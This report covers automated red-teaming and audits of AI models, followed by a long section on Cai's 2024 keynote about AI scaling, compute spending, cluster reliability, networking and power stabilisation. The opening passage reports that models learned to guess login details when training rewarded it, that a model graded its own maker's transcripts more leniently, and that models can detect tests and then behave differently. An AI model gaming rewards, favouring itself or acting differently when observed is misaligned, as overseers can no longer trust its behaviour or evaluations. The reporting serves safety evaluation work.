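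Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts before the release and that staff reviewed hundreds of transcripts themselves. In the automated audit, the model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

People found one of the more serious faults by reading training records. Some computer-use exercises had rewarded the model for guessing login details. Anthropic then built an automated test for this guessing and found it in every trial of every Claude model it had released. An audit showed that around half of the computer-use exercises rewarded cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic withdrew them until it could improve them. People noticed this problem before automated testing measured its extent, whereas Perez and colleagues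 had mostly described using an automated search to find possible faults for people to check.

Anthropic also reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, and that some behaviour is too rare to characterise with any feasible number of tests. Current models can also often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem that hardly arose with Gopher. When Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, it explained that the third version has an add-on that runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in real use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with over 170 scenarios.

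*CART* (2026), a newer tool, uses the result of each test to help choose the next, and varies later tests so that the search does not get stuck on one wording, as Gopher's did on invisibility. On every model where the comparison was possible, it found more failures than replaying a fixed list of tests. Neither its results nor the 42.3% from 2022 estimate how often a model fails in real use.

Professional red teamers have been slower to trust these tools. Of the 15 interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), published shortly before Petri came out, 11 had high expectations of automation but did not rely on the available tools. One reason for caution is that the field has no standard measure of whether a red-teaming exercise has succeeded, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out.

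## What has Cai said in public about scaling and infrastructure?

Almost everything known about Cai's views comes from Cai's keynote at Hot Chips on 26 August 2024. Hot Chips recorded its sessions for attendees, but there doesn't seem to be a public recording of this one, so the evidence is Cai's slides, ServeTheHome's live report and a few attendees' accounts. The first half of the talk was about why AI companies will want far more computing power, and the second was about what that requires of the hardware. The slides don't cover alignment, AI risk or governance, and a web search found no public statement by Cai on those subjects.

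### From predicting words to building clusters

Cai began by claiming that learning to predict text can teach a model about the world. The first example was a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews. They found a single artificial neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and using it to classify reviews gave the best results at the time.

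Cai generalised from this, arguing that to predict text well, a model has to capture the process that produced it, which for internet text is the world. On a slide, Cai called the idea "Grandiose" but defended it by appeal to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Given enough data, it learns to predict any source that a computer could simulate. No real computer can run it, so the theory describes what a perfect predictor would learn and doesn't establish how close a transformer comes.

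The same slide had the heading "Prediction is Compression". If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂(p) bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. The loss that developers minimise in pretraining is the average of this number of bits, usually in different units, and a model can lower it only by finding regularities in the text.

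Cai's second claim was that scale brings returns, citing OpenAI's own models as evidence. GPT-1 needed separate training for each language task. GPT-2 wrote coherent text and could attempt tasks without that training, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Cai's entry for GPT-4 was "Actually being useful". This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI changed other things too. For instance, it fine-tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, but not the original GPT-3, and some of GPT-4's usefulness surely came from that.

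The evidence is much better for the third claim, that the returns are predictable. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on a body of its own code, using only models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. GPT-4's actual final loss was very close to the forecast.

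Another forecast was about something nearer to practical use, the share of attempts at short programming problems that GPT-4 would get right. Here the small models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which, as ServeTheHome explains, stops the easy problems from dominating. On that scale, going from 1% to 10% on a problem counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The averages followed a power law:

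−mean(log success rate) = αC^−k

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

Cai followed these charts with a slide headed "What Log-Log Plots Obscure", which showed scores on MMLU, the exam-style test, without further explanation. Such plots obscure how much compute progress takes. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left. On logarithmic axes this power law is a straight line, which makes improvement look steady. The line also doesn't show how useful a drop in loss is to a user. GPT-4 was already scoring around 90% on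 MMLU, according to ServeTheHome, so a better model could hardly improve on that however far its loss fell.

Later research suggests that this predictability depends more on conditions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. They could not see a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. OpenAI tuned its models carefully and forecast only a loss and one kind of test, so its success doesn't mean that developers can forecast every skill they care about.

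### The case for more computing power, and the case against

If returns to compute are predictable, companies have a reason to keep buying it. Cai showed a chart by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, in which the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Cai made a similar argument about inference, the running of finished models for users: "Intelligence drives inference demand". ServeTheHome reports that the most capable models used most of the compute. That evidence is weakened by the fact that a large model uses more compute per token, so it could use most of the total while serving a minority of requests.

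Cai thought the world was planning for too little AI infrastructure and offered two precedents under the heading "Sometimes lines really do go up". One was solar power, where installations kept exceeding the International Energy Agency's forecasts. The other was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which lasted decades longer than many people thought possible.

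*Hot Chips 2024*, an audience member's review of the conference in the newsletter Irrational Analysis, puts Cai's talk in a category of its own, "Terrifying". The reviewer praises the technical half but attacks the economics. They question extrapolating the growth in training compute, which had slowed from 6.7 to 4.2 times a year. They argue that solar capacity beat the forecasts because Chinese state policy encouraged uneconomic expansion and manufacturers sold panels below cost. They also argue that Moore's law had always depended on newer chips being worth their price, and that the latest manufacturing processes had become too expensive for many products. Someone in the audience asked about the return on the investment, but the newsletter doesn't give Cai's answer.

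The author discloses heavy investments in chip companies, which would generally gain from the boom, so the warning doesn't look self-serving. In the same article, the author picks OpenAI as the conference's winner among private companies.

The objection about slowing growth is the weakest. According to ServeTheHome, Cai showed the slowdown and explained that developers had used up the easy gains by 2018 and that cost and power would matter more from then on. Though five years of growth at 6.7 times a year gives about ten times as much compute as five years at 4.2, Epoch AI dates the change to around 2018, so the slower rate had already lasted six years by the time of the talk. Epoch AI is also unsure of the exact figures, which depend on whether it counts two unusual game-playing systems.

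The solar objection is much better. Cai's chart shows that experts can underestimate how much of something people will build, but not that the builders make money. A scaling law doesn't show that either, because it predicts a model's error, not what customers will pay.

Two years later, Cai's forecast about the amount of computing looks right. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, though leading developers have published little since early 2025. The compute in AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, their computing power grew about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*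 (2026).

The glut that the newsletter feared had not appeared by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI found that the price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI thought that revenue growth was almost certainly unsustainable, but these figures do not fit the claim that there was "no meaningful demand".

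It is still unclear whether the spending will pay off. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that their total for the year is expected to be nearly three times that of two years before, and that investors are still watching for returns. According to Epoch AI, such spending now takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction.

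Cai also said that technology and economics were "ripe for scale this decade", and there is probably room for more scaling. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030, and that electric power is the most likely limit. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. If training compute grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release, it would reach that level around the end of 2029.

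The trend seems less likely to last much longer. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, which they can't do forever. After that, growing fourfold each year would mean more than doubling the industry's investment annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

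### What Cai asked of the hardware

Cai spent the second half of the talk on requests to chip and network designers, most of them about reliability. A large cluster has so many optical links that they can fail minutes apart. If a cluster has 500,000 links and each fails once in five years on average, some link fails about every five minutes, and any of these failures can stop the whole run.

Cai wanted the cheapest possible repair for each fault, and ranked the options from cheapest to most expensive:

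1. The training software catches the error and carries on.
2. The affected program restarts.
3. The GPU resets.
4. The whole machine reboots.
5. A technician removes the part and returns it to the manufacturer.

Anything beyond the first step can force the training run to restart from a saved copy of the model. Cai gave the example of a failed write to another GPU over the fast links between neighbouring chips. Ideally, the software would get an error it could handle, and nothing would need restarting.

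Another request was to limit the "blast radius", meaning how much else fails when one part breaks. A flapping network port, whose link keeps dropping and returning, should not disturb the ports beside it. An uncorrectable memory error should affect only the GPU where it happens, even when GPUs share memory. According to Irrational Analysis, isolating a flapping port is very difficult because a bad link creates electrical noise for its neighbours.

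Cai also asked for graceful degradation, in which a faulty part keeps working at reduced capacity. For instance, if a section of a machine's secondary memory fails, the system could switch off that section and keep using the rest, so that technicians can do more important work instead of replacing it.

Silent data corruption needs a different approach because it raises no error. Cai wanted operators to have fast, thorough, automatic tests for any GPU they suspected of producing wrong results, and to be able to run them without removing the chip from the data centre.

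The last problem was electric power. When thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together, the cluster's power use rises and falls sharply. Cai asked for power measurements with little delay and a way to control power separately from the training software. Cai also wanted "dynamic power sloshing", which presumably means moving unused power to wherever the cluster can use it.

### A network that survives failures

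OpenAI and several hardware companies have since dealt with much of the network problem. In May 2026 they published Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol for moving data between GPUs. The paper, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), lists Cai among over a hundred people in its acknowledgements, but not as an author. This suggests some involvement but doesn't show what Cai did, or when.

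The design first splits each GPU's network connection, typically into eight slower links that go to eight separate networks. This provides spare routes and simplifies the network. A switch with 64 fast ports can instead have 512 slower ones, so two layers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs, while a conventional design needs three or four layers.

MRC then spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of routes. Each packet carries its destination address in memory, so packets can arrive in any order. If a packet is lost, the sender immediately stops using that route and resends the packet by another. It later sends test packets to see whether the old route works again. Rerouting takes microseconds. On conventional networks it could take seconds or even tens of seconds, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and a broken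 link between a GPU's network interface and its first switch would end the training job.

In one run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical component made four such links flap. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute, then returned to full speed without crashing. During another run, on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four upper-layer switches without having to coordinate with the people training the model. Links between switches flapped constantly, but with so little effect that repairing them became a low priority.

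These results come from the companies that built the system, and they had no large cluster on which to compare MRC directly with the older protocol. In a test with 64 GPUs, the older protocol generally reached only half the possible speed on large transfers when it used a single connection, because separate streams of data collided on the same links. MRC can't keep a job running when the optical component on the GPU's side fails and takes down all its links at once. It also doesn't prevent silent data corruption, since a network can correctly deliver data that was already wrong.

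### Smoothing the power supply

A year after Cai's talk, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA addressed the power problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). Michael Petrov, who led hardware correctness for GPT-4's pretraining, is a co-author, but Cai is not. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while waiting to exchange results. Across a large training job, the difference can be tens or hundreds of megawatts.

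The frequency of the power swings can do more harm than their size. In the training job they measured, most of the variation came between 0.2 and 3 times a second, close to frequencies at which parts of the power grid naturally oscillate. Swings repeated at such a frequency amplify the oscillation, which can damage turbines or destabilise the grid. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove oscillations of this kind with swings of about 200 megawatts, smaller than a big training job could produce. The oscillations stopped only when operators disconnected the unit.

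Choukse and colleagues compared three remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filler software | Runs useless calculations whenever GPU activity drops | Wastes energy, slows training by up to 5%, and a crash in the filler can crash the training job |
| Minimum power setting on the GPU | The chip itself keeps power use above a set floor | Used 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power |
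| Energy storage in each rack | Charges while the GPUs wait and discharges while they calculate | Extra hardware, and very large storage needed to cover the start and end of a job |

The GPU setting still leaves swings of at least 20% of the chip's rated power, because the floor can't go above 90% and brief peaks reach 110%. That is too much for a utility that lets a 100-megawatt job vary by only 10 megawatts. The team recommends combining energy storage with GPU controls.

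Their work also supports Cai's request for faster measurements. Irrational Analysis had wondered whether "low-latency" meant 10 milliseconds or 200. The filler software has to act every 50 milliseconds to smooth swings that happen 20 times a second, but the reliable readings from NVIDIA's GPUs took 100. The team had to use faster activity counters and process the data every millisecond, which tied up many ordinary processors.

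Other engineers have since used the software approach to remove the training pulses completely on a very large cluster, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads a sudden 80% drop over tens of seconds. It also cites new data centres that failed to get approval because training could destabilise the grid.
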